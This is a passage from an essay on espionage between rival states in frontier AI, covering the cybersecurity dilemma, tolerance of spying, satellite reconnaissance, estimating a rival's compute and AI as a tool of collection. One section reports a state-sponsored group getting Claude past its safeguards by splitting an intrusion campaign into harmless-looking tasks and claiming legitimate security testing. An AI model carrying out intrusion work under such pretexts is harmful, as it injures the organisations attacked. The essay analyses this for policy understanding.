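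The essay also notes that people's image of the secret agent influenced how they saw all other intelligence collection, and even legitimate information gathering. In an AI rivalry, this could make a government suspicious of a foreign engineer who asks detailed questions at a conference. Herman writes mainly from a British and American perspective, but says less about how Soviet leaders saw Western spying.

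### The cybersecurity dilemma

In *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, Ben Buchanan (2017), then a researcher at Harvard, argues that two states that mean each other no harm but do not trust each other will often both find it prudent to break into each other's most important networks. He drew on technical reports of intrusions and on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the United States.

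One reason is that a cyber attack needs a lot of preparation. A state can build a missile at home and choose the target later, but code that does significant damage to a particular power station or weapons system usually has to fit the machines there. In a summary of his book for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research organisation, Buchanan says the attacker has to get into the network, study it, write code for it and sometimes test that code on a replica. This takes a long time, and the attacker cannot easily reuse the code against another target. A government that only wants the option of attacking in a future war therefore has to break in during peacetime.

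States also break into each other's computers to defend themselves. According to the Snowden documents, the NSA got into computers that Chinese operators were using for their own intrusions. It learned whom they had attacked, whom they planned to attack next and what tools they used, and could then prepare American networks. American officials regarded this as defence, but Chinese officials who discovered it would probably have disagreed.

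Buchanan argues that every intrusion into an important network is threatening, whatever its purpose. He points to attacks that wiped data from computers at Sony, the oil company Saudi Aramco and the Sands casino company. The attackers needed no more access than a defensive intruder would have. An intruder who enters a network to watch for attacks could therefore receive new orders and start destroying data. The target has to guess whether that will happen, and its guess will probably depend on how much it trusts the intruding state, how important the network is, and how dangerous it considers intrusions in general.

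Jervis's second variable is whether states can tell defence from offence. A state that is spied on has trouble doing so, and also has trouble telling collection from disruption. A human spy can become a saboteur too, but an intruder in a network may be able to switch from collection to disruption with a few commands.

Buchanan adds two conditions that make the dilemma worse. He thinks the situation is most dangerous when a state knows something about its rival's capabilities but remains very unsure about the rest. It then has more to react to than if it knew nothing, and more room for fear than if it knew everything. States also have no agreed sense of what is normal in cyberspace by which to judge a new intrusion. In frontier AI, too, a government can see that a rival's laboratory is making progress but not exactly how much, and the two states have no shared idea of what each may do to find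 out.

### An intruder in an AI developer's network

Buchanan's argument applies readily to a company that develops frontier models. Suppose A wants to know whether B's newest model, still unreleased, can find serious flaws in software. A could steal the company's test reports, which would require access only to the documents. But those reports may be out of date or omit the abilities A cares about most. To test the model itself, A would need access to the servers that run it.

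A model consists of its weights, so an intruder who can load them can often copy them too. If the intruder has taken over an administrator's account, it can probably also change or erase files. A could therefore use a single break-in to judge the model, steal it or damage it. B may not be able to tell afterwards which of these A intended, or even which it did. Copying leaves the original in place, so B may not notice a theft. If A had altered the training data slightly, B might have to check months of work before it could trust the model again. A could insist that it had only looked, but it could not prove this convincingly.

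The harms Herman describes would follow whether or not A was telling the truth. The company might give fewer researchers access to the weights, move its most sensitive work to machines with no internet connection, and stop sharing results between teams. Each measure would make theft harder, but would also slow the company's research and make its progress harder to judge from outside.

### Decades of hacking without a crisis

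Joshua Rovner doubts that spying is as dangerous as it sounds. In his essay for Engelsberg Ideas, he points out that great powers have spied on each other through computers for decades, and he finds no evidence that this has caused a crisis between them. Such spying may even ease tensions, because it lets rivals compete for information without using force.

In *Cyber War as an Intelligence Contest*, Rovner (2019) describes a contest in which rivals try to collect more and better information than each other and use it to their advantage. They also secretly undermine each other's morale, institutions and alliances, sabotage each other's capabilities, and put assets in place to collect information if a conflict starts. A military contest is usually more open, because a state that wants to deter an attack has to let others see its strength. An intelligence contest has no clear end, and it is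 rarely obvious who is winning. Rovner thinks threats do little to prevent it, since no combination of threats and promises will stop a rival service from collecting information. He makes an exception for major attacks on critical infrastructure, where a threat of retaliation is believable because the response would be ferocious.

Rovner's definition of an intelligence contest, however, includes sabotage as well as collection, so a government that learns it is in such a contest still does not know which of the two an intruder intends. Rovner observed in 2019 that the great powers seemed to have prepared to sabotage each other but had not gone further, perhaps because of the risk.

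The absence of a crisis makes it unlikely, though not impossible, that computer espionage carries a high risk of crisis in normal conditions. If the chance of a crisis were 11% a year, 25 years without one would still happen about one time in twenty. The record is much weaker evidence about what would happen during a military confrontation between great powers, because there have been few of those in the internet age.

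Buchanan had already disputed an earlier version of Rovner's case. Rovner and Tyler Moore had studied the aftermath of the Snowden leaks and of Stuxnet, the code that damaged Iranian centrifuges, and found little lasting harm. In his reply, *Cyber-Operations and the Misunderstood Doomsday Machine* (2017), Buchanan argued that Stuxnet was an exception because its designers had taken unusual care to limit the damage. Even operations meant only to gather information can go wrong. In 2012 Syria lost its internet connection, reportedly because an NSA espionage operation failed. Buchanan also warned that outsiders can seldom tell whether one secret operation was a response to another, so they should be wary of claims that an operation had no consequences.

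He thought the Snowden leaks had caused a strong reaction. Many governments required companies to store data within their borders, Brazil began laying its own fibre-optic cables, and several countries announced cyber commands modelled on the American one. Technology companies encrypted more of their products. These reactions did not amount to a crisis, but they closely match the slower process in which the targets of spying hide more and build up their own means of collection. Rovner offers good evidence against the idea that spying soon leads to war, but little evidence that this slower process is harmless.

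### What the reviewers added

Jon Lindsay, a political scientist then at the University of Toronto, discussed Buchanan's book in *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 6* (Nye, Kollars and colleagues, 2018). He accepted Buchanan's account of how intrusions work but not his conclusion that they are likely to escalate. He argued that states discovering serious intrusions had usually done nothing, imposed sanctions or responded in secret.

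Lindsay suggests that an intruder often does better to keep spying quietly than to attempt sabotage, because a failed attempt reveals its methods and ends its access. Lindsay also suggests that a state that discovers how deeply its rival has penetrated its defences may conclude that it would lose a war, and make concessions instead. Both sides can also learn from the contest. During the Cold War, American forces used intrusive intelligence collection to look for ways to destroy Soviet nuclear weapons, and when the Soviets detected these efforts, they learned where they were vulnerable.

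He also cites war games that the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider ran with American officials and officers. The players would not use cyber operations early in a crisis because they thought them too provocative. Later they preferred conventional force because they thought it more effective. This suggests that leaders may be cautious about launching cyber attacks, but it also partly supports Buchanan, since the players evidently expected the other side to be alarmed. The games do not show how a government would react if it found an intruder already inside its networks.

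Buchanan conceded in his roundtable reply that no state had yet answered a cyber attack with a military strike, but he was more worried about misjudgements. In the late 1990s, Russian spies stole large amounts of unclassified American data in an operation known as Moonlight Maze, and the deputy secretary of defence told Congress that the country was in the middle of a cyber war. In 1998, American officials discovered intruders in military networks and feared that Saddam Hussein's hackers were preparing a crippling attack. The intruders were three teenagers and a twenty-year-old doing it for fun. Neither mistake led to fighting, but Buchanan feared that a similar one could if it came during a crisis. Rovner disagrees with him less on this point than their exchange suggests. In his Engelsberg essay, Rovner accepts that leaders already preparing for possible war might take a newly discovered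 intrusion as a sign of attack.

Rebecca Slayton, who studies the history of computer security at Cornell University, questioned whether an intruder can wait as calmly as Buchanan supposed. The longer it stays in a network, the more likely the defenders are to find it, and an ordinary software update can make its tools useless. An intruder that wants to do damage may therefore feel pressure to act while it still can. AI companies often replace their models and reorganise their computing clusters, so intruders might lose access to their networks especially fast.

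Slayton also objected that states mostly do not break into networks to make their own networks safer. China, for example, steals industrial secrets for economic and sometimes military gain. To the extent that she is right, a company that has lost its designs has not mistaken a defensive act for a hostile one. Its government faces a rival with conflicting aims, and reassurance about motives would not bring the designs back. This limits how much of the alarm over AI espionage the intelligence dilemma can explain.

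A target may not know whether a state is responsible for an intrusion at all. Some Chinese hackers, for example, reportedly worked for the army during office hours and for themselves in the evening. Nina Kollars, a scholar of military technology, thinks such doubts might keep a government from retaliating against the wrong party. But *The cybersecurity dilemma in a nutshell*, an online summary of Buchanan's book, argues that a government unsure who attacked it may break into the suspects' networks to find out. Doubt could therefore prevent a military response and still lead to more spying.

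### Why governments let some spying pass

If governments often tolerate spying, they presumably gain something by doing so. *Spies in a Barrel* (bin Oslan and Johnson, 2024) mathematically models the choice of whether to tolerate it. Each of two states has an intelligence officer and a leader. In every round, each officer chooses how aggressively to spy, on a scale from 0 to 1, and that number is also the probability that the other side's leader learns of the spying and can act. The leader can let the spying continue, which preserves normal relations and the leader's own spying on the other state, or stop it, which ends both the spying on each side and the benefits of good relations.

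In a simplified version, normal relations are worth V to a government each year, its own spying is worth G, and the other side's spying does it L in harm. The government does better to tolerate the other side's spying as long as V + G is greater than L. In the full model, officers who want the game to continue keep their spying below the level at which the other leader would act. In this equilibrium, which bin Oslan and Johnson call "open secrets", the two governments know about each other's spying and jointly hide it from everyone else.

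The model implies that states with much to gain from each other should tolerate more spying. If the United States and China trade less and cooperate on fewer problems, V falls, and they may no longer tolerate an intrusion they would once have ignored. Strategic AI raises both G and L, so its effect depends on which government believes it has more to lose. In the model, tolerance is also harder to maintain when states punish captured spies severely or when the public demands a response. Bin Oslan and Johnson illustrate these theoretical results with historical examples but do not test them on data.

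Tolerance of spying probably also depends on unwritten rules. Rovner's paper in *Policy Roundtable*, a later debate on the same subject by Chesney, Smeets and colleagues, describes limits that rival services came to observe during the Cold War. They avoided harming each other's families, for example, and understood that kidnapping and torture were unacceptable. Such limits can keep the competition manageable, but Rovner adds that aggressive spying may prolong hostility between states that have reason to improve their relations.

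Michael Warner, a historian at the NSA and US Cyber Command, doubts that the old limits will carry over. Traditional intelligence work had to stay small to stay secret. Computer networks let a state reach millions of people or devices at once, and Warner believes operations on that scale are different in kind. Frontier AI developers are few, so spying on them might still resemble the older contest, in which a few services pursued a few well-guarded targets. Even so, the Cold War services took years to learn what the other side would accept.

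### From the U-2 to satellites

Spying from a distance seems less provocative than breaking in, and the history of aerial reconnaissance partly supports this. In the 1950s the United States built the U-2, a plane that flew so high some people thought nobody could intercept it. American pilots began flying it over the Soviet Union in 1956. Soviet radar operators tracked the flights and their government protested privately, but it could not stop them and had little wish to publicize that.

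On 1 May 1960, Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane and captured its pilot, Francis Gary Powers. American officials said a weather aircraft had gone astray. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, then revealed that the pilot was alive, which exposed the story as a lie. A summit in Paris collapsed later that month after President Dwight Eisenhower refused to apologise. The Soviet government had known about the overflights for nearly four years without a comparable crisis. In 1960, however, it had proof it could show the world, and both leaders had to respond in public.

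American engineers were already working on a replacement. According to *Satellites, Spy*, an encyclopedia entry, the first twelve attempts to launch a Corona satellite or recover its film failed, but the programme began to succeed in August 1960. States soon came to accept satellites. *Commercial Satellite Imagery Comes of Age*, in Issues in Science and Technology, explains that states have no grounds under international law to object when others photograph them from space. An aircraft that enters another country's airspace without permission, however, violates that country's sovereignty. It might also be carrying a bomb, whereas a camera in orbit cannot damage what it photographs.

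Early and Gartzke (2021), in *Spying from Space*, used data on pairs of states from 1950 to 2010 to test whether reconnaissance satellites make militarised disputes with high casualties less likely. Such disputes were significantly less likely if either the potential attacker or the potential target had satellites, and especially so if both did. In a summary for the Lowy Institute, an Australian research organisation, they report that the protection for states with satellites remained after they accounted for national power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries.

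They attribute the result mainly to the loss of surprise. A state with satellites can see an army gathering on its border, and the attacker knows that it can. The target then has less reason to strike first out of fear. Unlike most means of spying, satellites remain useful when everyone knows about them. Once a target discovers an intruder in its network, it can repair the flaw and end the access. A state with such a secret advantage may be tempted to use it before it disappears. Rovner gives the example of Israel, which started the Six-Day War of 1967 partly because it had excellent intelligence on the Arab armies.

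The study is good evidence that open, distant observation does not generally lead to war, but it does not measure how alarmed the observed states felt. Early and Gartzke argue that when one side has an obvious military advantage, the other usually makes concessions. Some of the peace they found may therefore come from weaker states giving way rather than feeling safer. Few states could launch reconnaissance satellites during those years, and statistical adjustment may not account for everything else that set them apart.

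Visibility also has limits as a deterrent. In January 2022, Early and Gartzke wrote for Good Authority that satellite images had prevented Russia from hiding its forces near Ukraine. They suggested that the loss of surprise might make President Vladimir Putin hesitate to invade, but noted that images could show what Russia was doing, not why. Russia invaded a few weeks later. One war does not refute a finding about averages over sixty years, but it shows that a government may attack even when others can see its preparations.

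States also resist observation from a distance. Rovner's Engelsberg essay describes how the Soviet Union targeted American defence contractors in the late 1970s for secrets that would help it hide from foreign observers. More recently, Russia and China have tested weapons that can destroy satellites.

### When a discovery causes alarm

Rovner concludes that political relations matter more than technology. States tolerate spying when their rivalry is predictable, even if it is unfriendly, and fear the worst when relations break down. The formula at the start of this section helps to explain why. When spying is routine, discovering it adds little to what a government already believes, so its reaction depends mostly on how likely it already thought an attack was. In a crisis, that estimate is high. But the method of spying also matters, because it determines how much harm the spy could do. An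 intruder in a data centre's control system could shut the centre down, while a satellite overhead could not, even if the state behind each wants only information.

Whether spying causes alarm also depends on publicity, as the U-2 affair showed, and publicity may be harder to avoid today. Buchanan notes that private security researchers now expose operations that governments would have kept secret, and that the Cold War had no comparable industry. A company that discovers a foreign service in its network may hire such researchers or have to inform its investors. The two governments could then be unable to quietly ignore the intrusion.

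The United States and China have long spied on each other in fairly predictable ways, which should limit the alarm that spying on AI causes. But satellite photographs of a data centre and its power supply don't show what the models inside can do. The most informative evidence is in the developers' networks, where a spy's access is hardest to distinguish from preparation for theft or sabotage. Both governments might treat such an intrusion as normal in a quiet year, but if one believed that the other was about to gain a decisive lead, the other could easily take the same intrusion for the first step in an attempt to stop it.

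## What spying can reveal about a rival's AI, and how AI changes spying

A satellite photograph of a data centre shows roughly how much computing power the owner has. Computing power limits what the owner can build, because training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips running together for weeks or months. The chips give off so much heat that the cooling equipment usually has to stand outdoors or on the roof, where it is hard to hide. An analyst can start from this equipment and work towards estimates of the rival's algorithms, unreleased models and plans, though the estimates become less certain at every step.

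### Data centres, power and chips

The fullest public attempt is a database kept by an American research organisation. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its researchers find sites through news reports, company statements and satellite images, and recognise them by their cooling units, backup generators and electrical substations. They count the cooling units, measure the fans and estimate how much heat each unit can remove. A simple formula then gives the power that the computers use:

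IT power = (capacity of each cooling unit × number of units) / cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. To estimate the number of chips, the researchers divide the result by the power that each chip and its share of the server need. If no document names the type of chip, they infer it from the chips the owner acquired about three months earlier. They express the total in "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100s (a common AI chip) that would do the same work.

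Epoch AI expects its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time, although the true cooling capacity could in theory be twice or half the estimate. Misreading the equipment can cause larger errors. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the researchers first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. A standard Amazon data centre can hold tens of thousands of chips but has no obvious fans outside.

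Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, an entry on a Chinese complex in Inner Mongolia, shows how such work proceeds. In March 2026 one building had cooling towers, but no water vapour rose from them and a crane still stood over the roof, so the researchers judged that the building was not yet running fully. By May they could see cars parked in front and coloured streaks on the fans, a sign that the fans were turning. By August they estimated the whole site at 170 megawatts and about 81,000 H100-equivalents. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish news report on the study, gives two checks on the estimate based on cooling. The cooling equipment on four buildings, one of them not yet in use, implied 286 megawatts, compared with 304 for the substation and 230 for the backup generators.

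The type of chip can matter more than the power. Xataka reports that Nvidia's latest chips are about 2.5 times as efficient as Huawei's, so an analyst who mistook one for the other would misjudge computing capacity by that factor. Some racks may also be empty. For a Horinger building still under construction, Epoch AI assumes that only about 76% of the planned capacity will be filled, which is the reported rate for the district.

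Photographs seldom show who uses a site or for what. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a larger Chinese complex of about 123,000 H100-equivalents that is only "possibly" used by ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. DeepSeek reportedly plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at another site in Inner Mongolia. TechNode (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, says DeepSeek wants the chips for answering users' requests and has no present plans to train models on them. From the air, a cluster of that size would look like preparation for a very large training run. Analysts learned its intended use from people familiar with the project, which is still only a plan.

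Adding up planned projects can overstate how much computing capacity a rival is building. China's official target for 2025 was 105 exaflops of AI computing (an exaflop is a billion billion operations per second). *China AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), a report by the intelligence company Strider and the American policy group SCSP, identified more than 750 exaflops of projected capacity. That figure included projects that developers had only announced, so it doesn't prove that China was building seven times what it admitted.

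National totals are even less certain. Epoch AI estimated in December 2026 that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing power, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. For China, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports two independent calculations that both came to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. It still describes the result as reliable only to within an order of magnitude, because nobody outside China knows how many chips smugglers have brought in or how much computing Chinese companies rent abroad.

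Estimates also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that rate, a six-month-old estimate of the largest site's power would be about a third too low. American local governments put many building and air-quality permits online, so Chinese analysts probably have a better view of American construction than American analysts have of Chinese construction.

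Job advertisements and the movements of researchers reveal a little about a rival's AI. A company that suddenly recruits engineers to adapt software to Huawei chips is probably preparing to use them. But an advertisement does not show whether the company hired anyone, and there is no accepted way to estimate from hiring what a model will do.

### Released models and the Chinese lag

Once a developer releases a model, others can test it. Many Chinese companies publish their model weights, so a foreign intelligence service can run the models on its own machines for as long as it likes. Analysts measure how far a Chinese model lags behind American ones by comparing their test scores and finding how much earlier an American model first did as well.

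*United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), a compilation on a financial news site, reports that the Institute for Progress, a Washington research organisation, and other Western experts put the American lead at around 6.5 months. The institute calculated that the United States had about 16 times as much computing power for training as China, which should have given it a lead of about 13 months. It estimated that Chinese companies had closed roughly half of that gap through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of another company's model. If American companies found a way to stop this, the measured lead might double without any Chinese laboratory becoming less capable.

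The size of the gap also depends on the test. On Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models, the best American model scored 1,503 in March 2026 and the best Chinese one 1,464. That 39-point difference means people would prefer the American model only about 56% of the time. But British and American government testers found Kimi K3, a leading model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, significantly behind the latest American models in cyber capabilities, as Heffernan also reports. A government worried about strategic AI should give more weight to the cyber tests.

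Even a thorough test shows only the minimum a model can do. Pruet, Makanju and two colleagues at OpenAI (2026) point out in *AI and International Security* that a model may fail a task when it reasons briefly but succeed when it has enough computing power to reason for longer, so a tester may stop too soon to see it succeed.

The best model may also still be unreleased. Suppose each side keeps its best model to itself for one to five months before releasing it. If the Chinese developer waits five months and the American developer waits one, a public lag of 6.5 months means a real lag of 2.5 months. If the waiting times are reversed, the real lag is 10.5 months.

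### What stays inside the laboratory

A better algorithm is harder to detect than a data centre. If a developer finds a way to train an equally good model with half the computing power, its existing data centres can train twice as many such models while looking the same from outside. Analysts can look for clues in published papers or in how well a released model performs for its size, but companies may not publish their most valuable methods.

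Leaks can fill the gap. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a leaked transcript in which Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, spoke in unusual detail about the company's computing systems and Huawei's hardware. It compares his claims with technical papers and supply-chain data. An intelligence service would check a stolen document the same way, but would also have to consider whether someone had meant it to be found.

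It is even harder to observe how a company uses its models internally. Pruet and colleagues note that major scientific progress used to require many people and large investments, which made some of it visible. If AI systems can do the research, a small data centre might produce an important military discovery that is almost impossible to detect from outside. Nobody has shown that current systems can do this on a large scale, but if they could, the size of a rival's largest site would be a much weaker indicator of the threat the rival posed.

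Uncertainty about a rival's intentions cannot be expressed as a factor of 1.4 or 10, because an analyst may simply be wrong about them. *Intelligence in a Transparent World*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that Israeli intelligence obtained a copy of Hamas's attack plan at least a year before 7 October 2023. An analyst also reported that a Hamas exercise matched the plan. Israel still failed to act, because the warnings contradicted what officials already believed. Similarly, a spy who stole a government's AI strategy would not know whether its leaders meant to follow it.

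People, rather than machines, hold much of what governments want to know. Mulligan (2026), a RAND researcher and former CIA case officer, writes about them in *Espionage in Our AI Future*, published in the CIA's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*. His views are his own. He worries that case officers, who recruit and handle agents, might hear something valuable about chips or model training and not report it because they didn't understand the jargon. He also thinks AI researchers may have unusual reasons to talk. Some are troubled by their work, and an appeal to safety might persuade them where an appeal to beat China would not.

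### How uncertainty becomes a worst case

To estimate what a rival can train, an analyst has to multiply several uncertain quantities, as in the table. The first range is the 80% range for power from Epoch AI's method, and the others are illustrative assumptions.

| What the analyst estimates | Main evidence | Uncertainty, as a factor either way |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical power | Cooling equipment, substations, permits | 1.4 |
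| Computing per unit of power | Chip purchases, reports of empty racks | 1.5 |
| Share of the site used for training | Company statements, leaks | 2 |
| Efficiency of the algorithms | Papers, released models, stolen files | 2 |

If the four errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and the combined range is a factor of about 3. A cautious planner who takes the high end of every row gets 1.4 × 1.5 × 2 × 2, or 8.4 times the best guess. If each row is an 80% range, with a 10% chance that the true value is above it and a 10% chance that it is below, the probability that all four quantities exceed their high ends is one in 10,000. Assumptions that each seem prudent can therefore combine to give a government an extremely unlikely estimate of its rival.

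It still makes sense for a government to plan for more than its best guess when underestimating a rival would do more harm than overestimating it. If each unit of underestimation causes a loss U and each unit of overestimation causes a loss O, the government minimises its expected loss by planning for the level that the rival has a probability of U/(U + O) of not exceeding. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must decide how many papers to stock. If underestimating does nine times as much harm, that probability is 90%. With the range in the example, the government should then prepare for a rival three times as strong as its best guess. If better intelligence narrowed the range to a factor of 1.4, it should prepare for a rival 1.4 times as strong, even if its best guess had not changed. Secrecy can therefore speed up the development loop even when the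 hidden programme is modest.

Analysts can sometimes put a limit on a worst case by asking what it would require. Epoch AI did this for Huawei, whose output depends on its supply of high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips. It supposed that in 2028 Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as China could supply. Huawei would then have roughly as much as Nvidia, which Epoch AI expects to have 11 times Huawei's supply without smuggling. But Epoch AI also expects Nvidia to get nine times as much computing out of each gigabyte, so Huawei's output would still be about 11% of Nvidia's. The calculation depends on forecasts for both companies, but others can check it.

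### The missile gap

The United States once armed itself against a Soviet missile force that mostly did not exist. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it used a version of the same rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American intelligence agencies could tell that the Soviet Union was able to build such missiles, but not how many it was building. In August 1958 they jointly estimated that it had the technical and industrial capacity to field 100 ICBMs in 1960, and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962.

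This was an estimate of what Soviet factories could do if the leadership gave them the highest priority. In public it became a forecast of what they would do, and the numbers grew. The columnist Joseph Alsop wrote in 1958 that the Soviet Union would have 1,000 ICBMs and the United States 70 by 1961. John F. Kennedy, then a senator, took up the "missile gap" that summer and made it an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. Khrushchev encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

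U-2 pilots had found no missile bases on anything like this scale, but they had photographed only part of the country when Powers was shot down in May 1960 and the flights over it ended. Officials could assume that the rest held as many missiles as they expected. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles, gave the highest estimates, while the Army and Navy gave much lower ones. President Eisenhower doubted that there was a gap, but he would not reveal secret photographs to prove there was none.

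The first successful Corona satellite brought back its film in August 1960, and later missions covered more of the possible missile sites. In June 1961 the agencies still estimated that the Soviet Union had between 50 and 100 ICBM launchers. In September they cut this to between 10 and 25. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence officer spying for Britain and the United States, had also reported that the missile programme was far weaker than Khrushchev claimed. Even the lower estimate was probably too high. The missile gap was in the United States' favour, and historians now believe that the Soviet Union may have had as few as four operational launchers.

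By then the United States had made its main decisions. Eisenhower had approved the large Atlas and Titan ICBMs, the smaller and cheaper Minuteman ICBM, and the submarine-launched Polaris missile. In March 1961 President Kennedy asked Congress to increase the planned Polaris fleet from 19 submarines to 29 and to double the capacity for producing Minuteman. The United States did not reverse these plans after the new count of Soviet missiles. By 1967 it had 1,000 Minuteman missiles, 54 Titans, and 41 submarines carrying a total of 656 missiles.

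Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, explained the decision in a speech in San Francisco in September 1967. He said there was no evidence in 1961 that the Soviet Union planned to build as many missiles as it could, but American planners felt obliged to prepare for the worst plausible case. With more accurate information about Soviet plans, he said, the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal. McNamara had reason to present the build-up as an honest mistake, and electoral politics and rivalry between the armed services also drove it. But his account matches the sequence of events. Intelligence collection corrected the estimate just over a year after the first successful Corona flight, too late to affect the main programmes.

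Governments could easily confuse capacity with intention in the same way over AI. A government that counts a rival's chips may assume that the rival will use all of them for the most threatening purpose, much as American officials assumed that Soviet factories would build all the missiles they could. The mistake would also be harder to correct. Analysts could disprove the missile gap by looking for launch sites, which were large enough to photograph, but no photograph could show that a rival did not have an advanced model. Satellite images can still help limit estimates of a rival's computing capacity. According to Epoch AI, they have shown that Horinger had only about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. To learn more, a government has to rely on released models, leaks, agents and intrusions.

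### AI as a tool of collection

Intelligence services already collect far more than their staff can read. AI can transcribe and translate intercepted calls, search photographs for particular vehicles and pick out documents worth reading. If 100 of a million intercepted messages matter, and a system finds 95% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest, analysts have about 10,000 messages to read instead of a million. They can feasibly read that many, although fewer than 1% of the flagged messages will be useful and five important ones will be missing.

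Amy Zegart, a Stanford scholar of intelligence, described how software and people can divide intelligence work in Stanford HAI's *Re-Imagining Espionage in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). An algorithm can count the trucks on a bridge, but a person has to work out what they are doing there. Software can also narrow down the suspected sites of Chinese anti-aircraft missiles, leaving analysts to examine those that remain. Language models have since taken on some of the interpretive work, such as summarising reports and suggesting explanations, though they can still produce confident-sounding falsehoods.

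Satellites are beginning to use AI to sort their own images in orbit. They can take more images than they can send to Earth, so some of the data arrives late or is never used. China in Space's *China's Space Enterprises Quietly Lead in-Space AI Compute Capabilities* lists Chinese satellites with onboard AI that scans images and flags items of interest. Clayton Swope, an American defence analyst, told The Business Times (*人工智能的下一个前沿？*, 2026) that the clearest security benefit of computing in orbit is analysing such images faster, which helps with surveillance, tracking and targeting.

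The main intelligence services have adopted AI, as far as outsiders can tell. CSIS reports that American agencies use it to process large amounts of video and imagery, and that MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, has reportedly used it to summarise information. China's Ministry of State Security has developed a system that can track American spies and other foreign agents. These reports give little idea of how well the AI works, which the services have good reason to keep secret.

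AI might also uncover some secrets without theft. Pruet and colleagues distinguish facts about people, such as what ministers said in private, from facts about the physical world, such as how a weapon works. Anyone clever enough can discover the second kind on their own. GCHQ invented public-key cryptography, a method of exchanging coded messages without first sharing a secret key, and kept it secret for years, but academic researchers discovered it independently. A capable AI might rediscover many such secrets at once. OpenAI staff present this idea as an open question, and it deserves some caution because the company sells such systems to governments.

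### Finding flaws and running intrusions

An intruder has to find a weakness in software, write code to exploit it, move through the network and recognise what is worth copying. Each stage used to need skilled people. AI models can now do parts of every stage, and they can work on many targets at once.

In the best-known case, Anthropic said in November 2025 that it had detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its model, Claude, to try to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. The operators broke the work into small tasks that looked harmless and told the model that it was helping with legitimate security tests. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, from exploring networks to sorting stolen data, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Only a few of the attempts succeeded. The model's output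 also sometimes included passwords that did not work or supposed secrets that were already public, so the operators had to check it.

Security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical evidence for others to confirm the attribution or the figures. The company also had an interest in showing that its model was powerful and that its monitoring worked. But it had direct records of what the operators asked the model to do, which outsiders investigating an intrusion seldom have. Anthropic's account is good evidence that a state service, or people working for one, could already automate much of an intrusion in 2025, but weaker evidence that automation made the campaign more successful.

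Government tests show the same trend. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute reported that the length of cyber tasks frontier models could complete unaided, measured by the time a skilled person would need, was doubling about every eight months. Its measurements in 2026 showed even faster progress. But most tests of this kind lack defenders who notice an intruder and respond, so they probably overstate what a model could do against a well-guarded laboratory.

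### Concealment, deception and human sources

Defenders can use the same tools. A company can have a model search its own software for flaws, where its complete source code gives it an advantage over an intruder. It can also use AI to watch its network around the clock for unusual behaviour. But it has to repair every serious flaw and get the repairs installed, while an intruder needs only one that the company has missed. AI is therefore likely to help careful defenders and leave slow ones worse off.

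AI helps counterintelligence most clearly against human spies. Following a trained officer used to take several teams, so only the most capable services could do it regularly. Mulligan explains that software can now match faces and movements across months of camera footage, link an officer to an agent who visited the same spot a week later, and flag a chance encounter as a possible handover. According to CSIS, a senior CIA technology official said in 2018 that in many places local services no longer needed to follow the agency's officers to know where they were.

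Mulligan nevertheless expects human sources to become more important. Once many states can afford good satellite images and automated analysis, these no longer give any state much advantage, but a well-placed agent still does. He compares this to betting on horse races. In the 1980s, gamblers with data and statistical models made large profits. Now every serious gambler needs the models and has them, so the advantage comes increasingly from judgement that the models lack. An agent might also reach information in computers with no outside connection, or know what a country's leaders intend.

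His other argument is about deception. If a government filled its telephone network with ten fake conversations for every real one of interest, using convincing voices and false information, only one in eleven of these calls intercepted by a rival would be real. If an agent could recognise 90% of the real calls and mistook only 10% of the fakes for real ones, 47% of the calls the agent picked out would be genuine. The agent would need to know only which calls took place, not what was said.

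This may be too hopeful about agents. Mulligan warns that agents can use language models to invent plausible reports, complete with forged photographs, and sell them to a service that has few ways to check them. Better surveillance also means a service will have fewer agents and meet them less often. Scarcity can make each human source more valuable, even as a government learns less from human sources overall. Mulligan writes about what services should do and offers few facts about what they are doing, so his argument is a reasoned forecast.

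### Who gains, and the cost of abstaining

Intelligence services currently seem to have the advantage in finding physical things, such as large data centres, which are hard to conceal. They also seem to have it in stealing data from poorly defended networks, because automated intrusion lets them try more targets. It is unclear who has the advantage at well-defended laboratories, while counterintelligence services have it on the streets of closely watched cities. Intentions may become harder to judge, because forged evidence is easy to produce. Pruet and colleagues think AI can both expose old secrets and make a rival's new discoveries harder to detect. If that is right, governments will collect more intelligence but remain unsure about what they most want to know.

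An intelligence service cannot easily go without AI, because it can learn more by using AI whether or not its rival does. Suppose each service can learn an amount 1 when neither uses AI. Using AI multiplies that amount by *k*, and a rival's use of AI in counterintelligence removes a share *d*. A service then gets *k* if it alone adopts AI, *k*(1 − *d*) if both do, and 1 − *d* if only its rival does. If *k* is 3 and *d* is 0.7, for example, those values are 3, 0.9 and 0.3.

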